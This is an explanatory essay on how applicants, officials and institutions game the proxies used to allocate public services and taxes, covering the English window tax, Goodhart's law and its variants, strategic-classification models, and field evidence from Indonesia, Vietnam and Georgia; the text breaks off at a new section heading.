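# How people and institutions game the criteria used to allocate public services

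## Why public services allocate by proxy, and what Goodhart's law says about it

Public services often have less to give out than people need. A transplant programme has fewer kidneys than patients, and a cash aid budget can't cover every poor household. Officials usually have an aim in allocating these goods, such as getting money to the poor. That aim is the rule's true criterion. But poverty is hard to observe directly, so officials may score something they can see, such as the material of a family's roof. The roof material is then a proxy, an observable measure that a rule uses in place of the true criterion. Once the proxy decides who gets what, people have a reason to alter it, and it may stop tracking the true criterion. Taxation has the same problem, since people can alter a proxy to lower their bill, and it provides a clear early example.

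### The window tax

William III introduced the English window tax in 1696, when he was short of money after a revolution, a war with France and a recoinage. The occupants of a house paid according to its number of windows. A speaker in the House of Commons recalled in 1850 that legislators had meant to tax property, and had taken windows as "the index of the value of houses". Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, trace the choice to the failure of the hearth tax of 1662, which charged two shillings for every fireplace and stove. Its collectors had to go indoors to count them, which people hated, but an assessor could count windows from the street.

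The number of windows would have been a proxy with ordinary measurement error even if no householder had reacted to the tax. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house renting for ten pounds might have more windows than a London house renting for five hundred.

Homeowners responded to the window tax, and its rates explain much of what they did. From 1747, a house with nine windows or fewer paid no window tax. A house with 10 to 14 windows paid 6 pence for every window, including the first nine. The rate rose to 9 pence per window at 15 windows and to a shilling (12 pence) at 20. Adding a tenth window cost the owner 60 pence, or five shillings, when the average income was a little under 20 pounds a year. Students of public services would call ten windows a cut-off. A cut-off is the score at which a person becomes eligible for something or moves up in priority, and in this case it was the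 number of windows at which the tax bill jumped.

Oates and Schwab collected tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 houses, most of them in Ludlow, Shropshire, and from 1761 to 1765 for another 170 houses in Wiltshire and Hampshire. Between the two periods, Parliament began taxing houses with eight or nine windows.

| Years | Tax step at | Houses two windows below the step | Houses one window below | Houses at the step |
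|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1747–57 | 10 windows | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 1747–57 | 15 windows | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 1747–57 | 20 windows | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 1761–65 | 8 windows | 5.1% | 27.4% | 2.9% |

Economists call this clustering on the favourable side of a cut-off "bunching". In the earlier sample only 3.0% of houses had seven windows, so the spike at seven appeared after the step moved down to eight. The two samples come from different counties, so they don't show the same houses before and after. Still, local taste in architecture can hardly explain a spike just under the tax step in both places. The historian M. Dorothy George also found that when the tax reached seven-window houses in 1766, the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven windows fell by nearly two-thirds.

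Many householders got below the steps by bricking up windows. In 1848 the head of the London carpenters' society told Parliament that he had taken out windows for almost every household on one Soho street. Other householders boarded their windows over until the collector had gone, or put a few sacks of grain in a living room to pass it off as an exempt store. Bribery among assessors was also common. In 1747 Parliament set a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice, at least twenty times the yearly tax on it. Evasion apparently fell a good deal after that, so the spikes in the table probably reflect windows that were actually bricked up more than false returns.

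Households that bricked up windows to avoid the tax lost daylight, a loss that tax receipts don't record. In a simulation that Oates and Schwab fitted to the Ludlow-era data, the tax lowered the average number of windows per house from 16.2 to 14.1, and led about 30% of households to choose a number just below a threshold where the tax rose. Those that stopped at nine windows paid no window tax, so the Treasury gained nothing from their lost daylight. Across all households, the simulated loss beyond the tax itself was 13.4% of revenue, a figure Oates and Schwab offer only as an order of magnitude.

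### Why services use proxies at all

Public services mostly cannot deal with scarcity by raising the price, as a shop does, because cash aid or a donated kidney is supposed to go to someone for a reason other than the ability to pay. They can choose recipients in other ways, such as by lottery or by an official's judgement of each case. The American social scientist Donald Campbell considered both in a 1970s paper on evaluating social programmes, reprinted as Campbell (2011). He observed that administrators told to draw lots felt that they were "playing God", but did not feel this when they relied on their own judgement, which he called "incompetent and partisan". He took more seriously the objection to lotteries that need comes in degrees and a scarce place should go to the neediest.

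If officials can express need as a number, they can rank applicants and apply the ranking strictly. Campbell favoured this, partly because a strict cut-off lets researchers compare the people just on either side of it, and partly because he expected it to be cheap to run and fairer than what it replaced. He also expected administrators to resist, since they like to make exceptions even to rules they wrote themselves. Officials can also use the number to explain a refusal, and a colleague with the same file would have given the same explanation.

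None of this requires the number to measure the right thing, and cost pushes services towards numbers that do not. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that "easy to measure is rarely the same as important", and says people are often tempted to use the easy measure without asking what better data would be worth. Sometimes the true criterion cannot be measured however much is spent. Schools are meant to produce informed citizens and capable workers, but those results take decades to appear and people may disagree about what they are, so school systems use grades and completion rates instead.

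Manheim also lists simplicity, fairness and trust among the qualities a designer should want in a measure. These are sound reasons for publishing a simple rule, but an applicant who understands a rule well enough to trust it may also be able to work around it.

### Goodhart, Strathern, Campbell and Lucas

Writers on public policy usually cite the bricked-up windows as an example of Goodhart's law, but Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, was describing monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money in the economy to hold down inflation. Money can be defined in several ways, and each bank chose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and a property crash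 could explain some of the breakdown, but that it seemed worst in the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody cheats. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales may well predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, since couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation was real, but it depended on customs that the policy gave people a reason to drop.

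The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came two decades later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997, following Keith Hoskin, in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the auditing of British universities. Popular accounts often attribute the sentence to Goodhart and date it to 1975, as an article in the magazine Nautilus does. But Goodhart was writing about a relationship between two economic quantities, and Strathern about a measure used to judge people and institutions. Her claim is also less qualified than Goodhart's. He said that a regularity tends to collapse, while she said that the measure stops being good, which doesn't allow for a proxy that gets somewhat worse but remains worth using.

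Campbell had reached a similar idea independently and, by Manheim's account, first. He argued that the more decision-makers use a social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". To support the first claim, he compared votes with census counts in Chicago. People there trusted the census but suspected the vote, even though the vote had far more elaborate safeguards. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

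For the second half, Campbell drew on research into American police departments, some of which came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could distort the statistic by leaving a complaint unrecorded until they had solved it. The pressure also affected sentencing, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the unsolved burglaries on the books, in many cases probably ones he had not committed. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. It shows that both kinds of damage occur, but not how often.

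The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976, concerns forecasting. People's decisions depend partly on the policy in force, so a pattern estimated under one policy is no safe guide to what will happen under another. Lucas proposed modelling how people will respond to the new policy and forecasting from that. Because his critique comes with this remedy, Steele finds Goodhart's law more pessimistic. Goodhart considers that his law contains the core of Lucas's argument and goes further, because it also covers the people who set the target, who want to announce a success and may choose not to notice when someone is manipulating the result.

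The four claims differ when applied to a single case, such as a ministry that gives cash to families with thatched roofs. Goodhart's law predicts that thatch and poverty will go together less closely than they did in the survey behind the rule. On Strathern's wording, the roof is no longer a good test of who is poor. Campbell would also have worried that families were putting off a sound roof to keep the grant. An economist following Lucas would tell the ministry to estimate how many families would keep or put up thatch to get the grant before setting a budget, rather than rely on the old survey.

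### Gaming, and who does it

Goodhart did not use the word "gaming". Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, note that the term became current in public administration in the early 2000s and that writers seldom define it carefully. A workable definition is a response that moves the proxy in the rewarded direction without moving the true criterion the same way. An applicant for a poverty grant, for example, might look poorer without becoming poorer. Campbell describes a school programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to test items, so scores could rise without any general gain in learning.

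Gaming by falsification makes the recorded value differ from the real one. Oates and Schwab mention the recorded heights of French conscripts, which include too few men just above the army's minimum of 1.57 metres and too many below it. Men cannot change their height to avoid the army, so the measurements must have been wrong. A real response is an actual change in behaviour or circumstances that someone makes because the rule rewards it, such as permanently bricking up a window. Real responses are not always gaming. A hospital that hires more nurses to meet a limit on waiting times has shortened the waits, which is the purpose of the limit.

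Hood and Piotrowska use "gaming" more narrowly. They exclude clear fabrication and compare gaming to tax avoidance rather than tax evasion. Their classic example is a Soviet cartoon about a nail factory that meets a production target set in tons by making one enormous nail. The nail is real and no rule forbids it, but it is plainly not what the planners wanted. The wider sense, which includes fabrication, is more useful for studying public services, because false reports and real changes to what is measured can produce the same spike below a cut-off, and someone reading the figures may be unable to tell which caused it.

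Applicants are the obvious people to game a rule, since they want the benefit and know their own circumstances best, but other people can also influence many proxies. The officials or insurers who keep the record can alter it, as the bribed window assessors did, and an insurer that receives more money for sicker members has a reason to record more illness. Where a treatment counts as a sign of urgency, a clinician's choice of treatment can move a patient up a waiting list. Staff can also game the targets that governments use to judge services. Campbell cites an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in work, who then concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

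Calling a practice gaming does not by itself condemn it. Hood and Piotrowska expect people to disagree about what counts as gaming, since what one person considers manipulation another may consider a sensible workaround in a good cause. A clinician who steps up a patient's treatment may be doing her honest best for that patient, at the expense of one she will never meet. The law doesn't separate harmful cases from harmless ones either. Bricking up a window to save tax was legal, but in Carlisle in 1781 a physician traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people to a house where six poor families lived behind windows walled up for that reason. One reviewer advised Oates and Schwab to treat the physician's diagnosis with caution, but medical officers were worried enough about bad ventilation in such houses to petition Parliament to abolish the tax. A householder who passed off his living room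 as a grain store was cheating the Treasury, but his family kept their light and air.

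## How a rewarded proxy loses its information

Goodhart did not say how far a regularity would collapse once officials used it for control. Economists and computer scientists have since built simple models of how people respond to a rule. In these models, a proxy can lose no information despite a great deal of gaming, or lose half its information when only some people game it.

### How far one person will go

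Suppose a service pays each applicant a + b·x, where x is her recorded score, a is a flat sum and b is the extra payment for each point. Her natural score is the score she would have if nothing depended on it. She can raise her recorded score above that level by some amount m, but doing so takes money, effort or risk. The standard model sets this burden at (c/2)·m², where c is larger for people who find the score harder to move. Because m is squared, each further point adds more to the burden than the last, which is plausible if people make the easy changes first.

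Raising the score by m brings in b·m and costs (c/2)·m². A small further step is worth b per point and costs c·m per point, so the applicant carries on until the two are equal:

m = b / c

Economists call this her best response. If each point pays 6 pounds and c is 3, she adds two points, which earn her 12 pounds and cost her 6. A third point would earn another 6 pounds but cost 7.50. The flat sum a does not affect her choice, because she gets it whatever she does. Her natural score does not affect it either, so a comfortable applicant will add as many points as a desperate one who faces the same costs. Doubling the payment per point, or halving c, doubles the number of points she adds.

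### When everyone games alike

If c is the same for everybody, every recorded score rises by b/c and the ranking doesn't change, so a service that helps the top hundred applicants would still help the same people. A service that pays by the point would overpay, but it could recover the excess by lowering the flat sum.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, extend this to formulas that combine many proxies. They assume that a statistician estimates the formula from old records, which nobody had a reason to alter, and then publishes it. Later applicants can alter their proxies, and all face the same known costs of doing so. If the statistician doesn't allow for this, each proxy inflates the prediction by the square of its weight, divided by the cost of altering it, so doubling a proxy's weight quadruples the error it causes. Because the total error is the same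 for every applicant, the statistician can remove it by lowering the constant in the formula.

The correction changes if the difficulty of altering a proxy depends on the size of the change relative to the true value. For example, a school funded by enrolment may find each invented pupil as easy to add when it adds 50 to a roll of 1,000 as when it adds five to a roll of 100. Gaming then inflates scores in proportion to their true values, so the statistician has to lower the weights. If the old records give a weight of 1 and c is 2, the corrected weight is about 0.73. At that weight everyone inflates the proxy by about 37%, and the prediction is right again because 0.73 times 1.37 is about 1.

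Applicants keep gaming after such a correction because the formula now corrects for gaming, so anyone who stopped would receive less. In the example with 6 pounds a point, each applicant spends 6 pounds on manipulation to receive what she would have received if nobody had manipulated. Hennessy and Goodhart call this an inefficient equilibrium and note that a statistician who cares only about accuracy has no reason to count the waste.

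### When some people game more than others

A proxy loses information when some applicants can manipulate it more easily than others. Suppose that applicants' scores would equal their need exactly without gaming, and that need has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. Half the applicants add two points by gaming, and the other half can't add any. The average gain is one point, and every applicant's gain is one point away from that average, so gaming contributes a variance of 1. If the two groups are equally needy on average, gaming is uncorrelated with need, so the variances add up to 2 and need accounts for only half of the total. The squared correlation between score and need has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

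Gaming changes who gets help more than one might expect from that figure. Suppose that need follows a bell curve and the service has places for half the applicants. About 84% of those who can game get a place, against 16% of those who cannot, although the two groups are equally needy. The average recipient is then 0.48 points needier than the average applicant, compared with 0.80 points if nobody gamed. With a lottery the difference would be zero, so the gamed score is still well worth using.

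Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, give the general result. In their model people differ in their natural action, which corresponds to the natural score, and in their gaming ability, which corresponds to 1/c. The recorded score mixes the two. As the stakes rise, an observer learns more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions. Changing the payment per point in the example above shows the trade:

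| Payment per point | Points added by those who can game | Squared correlation of score with need | Squared correlation of score with gaming ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Half the original | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Original | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Double the original | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A companion paper by Frankel and Kartik, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, summarises a rule's vulnerability to gaming in one ratio. The ratio rises with the stakes, the ease of manipulation and the spread of gaming ability, and falls as natural scores become more spread out. If everyone is equally able to game the rule, the observer loses no information, however much people game.

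How informative a score remains also depends on who is good at gaming it. In tests, Frankel and Kartik expect ability and gaming to go together, since better-off pupils tend to have both better schooling and more help with test preparation. For cash aid the opposite seems more likely, because the poorest applicants may have the least time, literacy and contacts. With the same spreads as in the example, the squared correlation of score with need is 0.75 if the correlation between need and gaming ability is 0.5, but only 0.25 if it is minus 0.5.

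Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's scores to additional observers can make the scores less informative for the observers who already used them. This can happen when governments reuse a score. If one ministry designs a poverty score for a cash grant and a second ministry then uses it to award heating subsidies, applicants have more to gain from manipulating their scores. The cash grant may then reach fewer poor people, even though its rules haven't changed.

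Gaming spreads scores out but keeps them in the right order if people who rank higher on the true criterion can also raise the proxy more easily. Thatch might work this way as a sign of poverty, since a family that could never afford an iron roof gives up nothing by keeping thatch, while a richer family gives up a dry house. Lying on a form, however, is probably about equally easy for both families. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) found in simulations that manipulation can even improve predictions if the people who manipulate are the ones the rule is meant to select.

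Something like this seems to have happened in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) found that the gap between high-income and low-income students was wider on the entrance exam, which fits the idea that wealthy students prepared for it. But the entrance exam scores also predicted students' results at university better than the low-stakes scores did. Preparation may have taught students something useful, or the students who prepared well may also have been those who would study well later. This is good evidence that higher stakes need not make a score less informative, even when they widen the gap between rich and poor applicants.

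### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A score can match need poorly even if nobody has gamed it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting or acting on a proxy can go wrong, and only one requires people to respond strategically.

Regressional Goodhart is the term for what happens when someone selects on a measure that contains random error. Suppose a poverty survey has errors that vary as much as need does. The families with the highest scores will include some that are very poor and some whose errors happened to run high. If both need and error follow bell curves, a family that scores two points above the average is, on average, only one point needier than average. The squared correlation between score and need is 0.5, as in the gaming example, but here nobody has changed their behavior in response to the survey. *Embedded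 Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, suggests that this variant is the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows the size of the errors can discount the scores to match. Discounting gives officials a better estimate of how poor the selected families are, but officials still can't tell which families they selected by mistake.

Random error does more damage when very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the damage is small. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Clerical mistakes might follow this pattern. A clerk who drops a zero from an income makes a comfortable household look destitute, so a programme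 that takes only the very poorest on paper could fill up with households whose incomes were mistyped.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when officials select cases from a range in which the usual relationship between a proxy and need breaks down. For example, a council might treat low electricity use as a sign of poverty. The sign may be reliable among most households, but the lowest readings may come from holiday homes that stand empty for much of the year. If the council helped only the homes with the lowest 1% of readings, much of its money could go to the owners of these holiday homes, none of whom had tried to look poor. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond the data and describes it as harder to anticipate than random error.

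In causal Goodhart, the official's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A ministry might hand out iron sheets to families with thatched roofs because iron roofs and prosperity go together. The families would stay drier but would be hardly any richer, and the ministry could no longer identify poor families by their roofs. In Manheim and Garrabrant's school example, pupils' scores on two tests go together partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, that shared cause changes and one score predicts the other less well. The pupils may be no worse off, but further training or selection based on the scores may achieve less.

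Adversarial Goodhart, the variant that the best-response model describes, requires other people with aims of their own. Some of these people already had goals that differed from the regulator's, while others acquired a motive only when the regulator offered a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the effect of a reward with a possibly apocryphal story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Björkegren and colleagues cite a better-documented case from public services, a field study in which a new census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey.

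The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional one does not resemble what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection is persuasive as history. Goodhart described a relationship that broke down after central banks began to use it, whereas random error is there from the start and need not grow when officials announce a reward. But the distinction is useful in practice, because officials need to know how well the proxy worked with its ordinary errors before they can blame a poor match on gaming. A survey taken before the reward provides that baseline.

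### Gaming and improvement

In the best-response model, an applicant raises her score without changing anything else about herself. That fits a false declaration of income but poorly describes a pupil who studies for an exam. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, therefore ask when an evaluator can design a rule that encourages the effort she wants. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven ways in which teachers prepare pupils for tests: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. According to Koretz, supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three.

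Kleinberg and Raghavan consider a teacher who grades a pupil, whose time is limited, on a test and on homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework only. The teacher can still get the pupil to study by counting both scores, because matching the effect of one hour of study would take two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying, which is more than an hour in total. If the points simply add up, study is the best use of the pupil's time under any grade that gives the test between one-third and two-thirds of the weight. If the grade is based on the test alone, cheating is the best use.

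If cheating and copying each brought 5 points an hour, the pupil could replace an hour of study with 48 minutes of the two, and no choice of weights would make him study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can induce a given kind of effort only if people cannot swap it for a mixture of activities that takes less effort and scores at least as well on every measure. If some rule that rewards higher scores can induce that kind of effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each measure, which in a real school or hospital she may not.

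An evaluator could also avoid gaming by using only measures that nobody can affect, but Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that this would remove the incentive to improve. They also mention a harmful response that few people would call gaming. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied a child welfare agency whose risk score took account of a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. She argued that families might avoid this help for fear of a high score. Their children would be no safer and could well be worse off.

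In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. A rule encourages improvement if the average value of the true criterion rises after people respond to the rule, and gaming if it does not. Their main example is an employer who favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule will raise applicants' skill. If skilled programmers merely happen to contribute more, applicants will contribute more without becoming more skilled. The employer would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

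Miller and colleagues show that rewarding something that does not cause the desired result can still encourage that result, depending on how hard people find each way of getting the reward. A vaccination certificate does not protect a child from disease, but a school that demands one will raise the number of protected children if forging it is harder than getting vaccinated. If forging becomes easy, the same demand will produce forgeries. Miller and colleagues also prove that any reliable method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to work out which variables cause which. A ministry that knows only which traits go together in a survey therefore cannot count on finding such a rule.

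"Improvement" is an awkward word for services that allocate by need, because these services reward people for being badly off. A parent who gives up work to qualify for a poverty grant really has become poorer. Her score is still accurate, so it has lost no information about her need, and she has not gamed the grant by the definition used for gaming. But the grant's designers did not want her to stop working. A rule can therefore cause harm by changing people's actual circumstances, even when its proxy tracks need perfectly.

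### Where the model predicts the most gaming

Many services accept applicants on one side of a cut-off and refuse the rest, rather than giving more for each extra point, and this changes who responds. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant reads it and decides whether getting accepted is worth the effort or expense of changing his features. Because the Jury moves first, it should choose the rule that will classify people best after they have responded, even if another rule fits the original data better. The paper gave its name to a line of research in computer science.

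*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) works out how people respond when each point costs the same. If acceptance is worth 300 pounds and a point costs 100, everyone up to three points below the cut-off will raise their score to exactly the cut-off. People further below won't, because reaching the cut-off would cost them more than acceptance is worth, and people already past it have nothing to gain. Where the score combines several proxies, people change the one that raises their score most per pound. With a cut-off at 50, applicants who would naturally score 47 end up with the same score as applicants who were already at 50. Officials therefore lose information at the cut-off, where they make their decision. If everyone could raise their score by up to the same number of points, officials could recover that information only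 by moving the cut-off.

High stakes increase gaming under both kinds of rule. A larger payment per point raises b/c, and a more valuable benefit makes it profitable for people further from a cut-off to reach it. Low manipulation costs also increase gaming. Denying that you own a television is easy if nobody checks, whereas selling it means losing it, so the model predicts more false reports than real changes wherever checks are weak. In a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, participants altered their text messages, which are cheap to send, more than their calls.

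People close to a sharp cut-off respond to it most, because one more point can get them the entire benefit. Under the window tax, for example, a tenth window cost a household ten times as much as an eleventh, which is consistent with unusually many houses having exactly nine.

These predictions assume that people know the rule and calculate well. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the assumption that people fully understand the rule or what causes what. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers people who understand the rule but do not weigh gains and losses as the model assumes. Some fear the losses from manipulation more than they value the gains, and do nothing even when manipulating would leave them better off. Others misjudge their chances or fear rejection so much that they manipulate more than they need to. The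 direction of the model's predictions is therefore more trustworthy than their size. If an official raises a cut-off because they expect everyone near it to game it, they will turn away qualified applicants who left their scores alone.

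## Applicants who change what they report or how they live

An applicant who wants a better score can usually get one in several ways, some much harder than others. The easiest is to omit or misstate something when an official asks. She can also request a second assessment, which takes time and may expose her to a penalty. For some services she can change her circumstances on paper, for instance by registering at a relative's address. The hardest option is to change how she actually lives, by selling a cow, turning down work or sending a child to a different school. The best-response model predicts that people will mostly choose the easier options, and studies of cash aid and school admissions largely support this.

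### Misstating what one owns or earns

Rich countries can usually check an applicant's income against tax records. In poorer countries most people work informally and have no such records, so many governments use a proxy means test, a poverty score that estimates a household's income from visible traits such as the material of the floor, the number of children and whether the family has a refrigerator. Statisticians calculate the weight of each trait from a survey that also records household income or spending. People who answer the questionnaire can see which traits are on it, but governments almost always keep the weights secret.

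For a household, a proxy-means test works like a tax on possessions. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) puts the implied tax in Indonesia at about 15% of consumption for a family that fully understood the formula. Indonesians often tell of people who throw a tarp over the television or motorcycle when they see an interviewer coming. The government let Banerjee and colleagues build an experiment into its poverty census to test whether families only hide such things or also stop buying them.

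Between June and August 2015, interviewers visited 25 million households, the poorest 40% or so of the population. The questionnaire already covered dozens of traits, and the researchers added two more questions, which varied at random among the country's 34 provinces. For the first, interviewers asked households in some provinces whether they owned a flat-screen television and households in the others how many rooms their house had. For the second, assigned separately, they asked about active SIM cards in some provinces and modern toilets in the others. The government never used these answers to select anyone, but households did not know that. Officials had held meetings in every village to explain that the census would decide who received benefits. Most questions reappear from one census to the next, so a family could expect to be asked about televisions again.

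About six months later, a national survey asked some 290,000 households about all four items. The survey has no connection with benefits, but in provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households that reported owning one was 1.7 percentage points (15%) lower. (An earlier draft, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018), gave 16%, the figure Björkegren and colleagues quote.) Reports of rooms, toilets and SIM cards did not change. By March 2017 the difference in reported televisions had disappeared.

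To check whether families really owned fewer televisions, Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from a market research firm whose retailers account for 85 to 90% of the large flat screens sold in the country. A 15% fall in ownership over six months would have required sales to drop by 61%. Sales did not drop at all, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the decline in reported televisions therefore came from families not reporting sets they owned. Phone companies' records showed no fall in SIM cards either, though these figures are less precise.

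Televisions were probably the item most worth hiding. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that if the government had scored the new answers, many owners would have raised their chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points by denying that they had a television, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Families did not know these numbers, but only 11% of households had a flat screen, so they could guess that owning one made them look well-off. A television is also easier to hide, since it fits under a tarp, than the number of rooms, which an interviewer can count by walking through the house.

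The sales result is strong evidence about the effect of adding one question, but weaker evidence about proxy means tests as a whole. Households in every province already faced questions about motorcycles, refrigerators and livestock, and the experiment could not show whether those questions had discouraged anyone from buying these things. The reporting result is somewhat fragile, because without adjustments for earlier differences between provinces it does not survive a correction for testing four items at once. If it is right, the damage extends beyond the benefit programme, since Indonesia calculates its official poverty rate from the same survey in which people concealed that they owned televisions.

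In Vietnam, income was the easiest thing to misstate. Households accepted into the National Anti-Poverty Program received benefits such as free health insurance, school subsidies and cash, worth roughly as much as the rural poverty line. Local officers drew up a shortlist based on housing and possessions, compared each family's income per person with a published cut-off, and then put the list to a village vote. The government raised the cut-off at the start of each five-year phase. Nguyen's *Bunching and Learning in Targeting Poverty* looked for bunching at the cut-off in a national household survey. As in Indonesia, officials did not use the survey to select households.

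| Survey year | Rural cut-off (dong per person per month) | Excess households at the cut-off, as a share of the population | The same excess, relative to the number of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100,000 | 1.6% | 17.5% |
| 2004 | 100,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 2006 | 200,000 | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| 2008 | 200,000 | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 2010 | 200,000 | none | none |
| 2012 | 400,000 | 1.0% | 8.4% |
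| 2014 | 400,000 | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The bunching of households just below the income cut-off moved each time the cut-off changed, and then faded. The main earners in these households worked almost exactly as many hours as those in households just above the line, so Nguyen concludes that families were misreporting their income rather than working less to qualify.

Nguyen argues that the bunching faded because officers learned to rely on housing, which they could inspect themselves. Over two years within a phase, having a better house reduced a family's chance of acceptance by a growing amount, while reported income became no more useful for predicting who was accepted. The same shift did not occur from one phase to the next, when officers had to get used to a new cut-off. Reported income seems to have counted for less than the published rules implied, since only 18% of accepted households reported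 an income below the cut-off. Rising incomes could also explain the fading, because the cut-off stayed fixed within each phase and fewer families remained near it. To address this, Nguyen looks only at households whose housing had not changed, and finds that officers still came to give housing more weight. This supports the claim that officers changed how they judged applicants, but rising incomes could still explain part of the fall in bunching.

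Nguyen suggests that something similar happened in Indonesia, where families may have stopped hiding televisions once they found that it did not help. The timing makes this doubtful, because Indonesia did not use the 2015 census to choose recipients until early 2017, only a couple of months before the survey in which the effect had vanished. Families may instead have forgotten about the question.

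### Asking for a second assessment

Georgia, in the South Caucasus, also uses a proxy means test for its main cash benefit, Targeted Social Assistance. A lower score means a poorer household and a larger payment. Under the 2019 schedule, a family scoring between 60,001 and 65,000 received 30 lari (about 10 dollars) a month for each member, plus 50 lari for each child. A family scoring above 65,000 received only the child payments. Crossing that line would lose a family of four 120 lari a month, and households in this group had an average income of 288 lari.

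A family that thinks its score is wrong can request a new interview after a year. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) uses records of every interview from 2015 to 2019, including who requested it. The distribution of first scores was smooth around the cut-off of 65,000, so families had not managed to aim for it at the outset, but final scores bunched just below it. About 10% of families with a first score just under the cut-off requested another interview, compared with about 30% of those just over it. The share of families with interviews started by the agency did not jump at the cut-off.

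Some of the bunching would have appeared even if every family had told the truth. Scores contain random error, so if families just above a cut-off ask for a second measurement and families just below it don't, some families will move below the cut-off by chance and none will move above it. Families whose scores were wrongly high also had good reason to appeal. McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat a request for a second measurement as an attempt at manipulation, which is too harsh on these families.

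Answers that changed between interviews are better evidence of gaming. Families that had asked for an interview were more likely than those the agency had re-interviewed for its own reasons to have lost their livestock and other movable farm assets by the second visit. Their land and the quality of their houses showed no such change. A family might have sold its cow or moved it to a cousin's field for the day, and the records don't show which. If families sold their animals, they gave up food and income to look poor.

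About 45% of requests led to a higher payment. If the interviewer judged a family's information unreliable, the agency suspended all of the family's benefits for at least 12 months. The families who asked for interviews because of the cut-off were somewhat poorer and more often rural than others with similar scores. They had animals to hide and needed the money more, although one might expect the poorest applicants for cash aid to be the worst at gaming.

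McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that 403 extra households reached the higher payment, at a cost of 109,266 lari a month including the additional visits. This equals 25% of what the programme had been paying households with first scores between 65,000 and 70,000, a high percentage partly because those households had been getting only child payments. The cost is a much smaller share of the whole budget. They regard it as a lower bound, since it leaves out any tax lost when people work less. They also find that women took more formal jobs after a failed attempt but not after a successful one, and infer that the benefit discourages work. The evidence for this difference is thin, because the estimated rise in steady formal employment was 37.5 percentage points after failure and 29.6 after success, and the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the first.

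### Changing an address on paper

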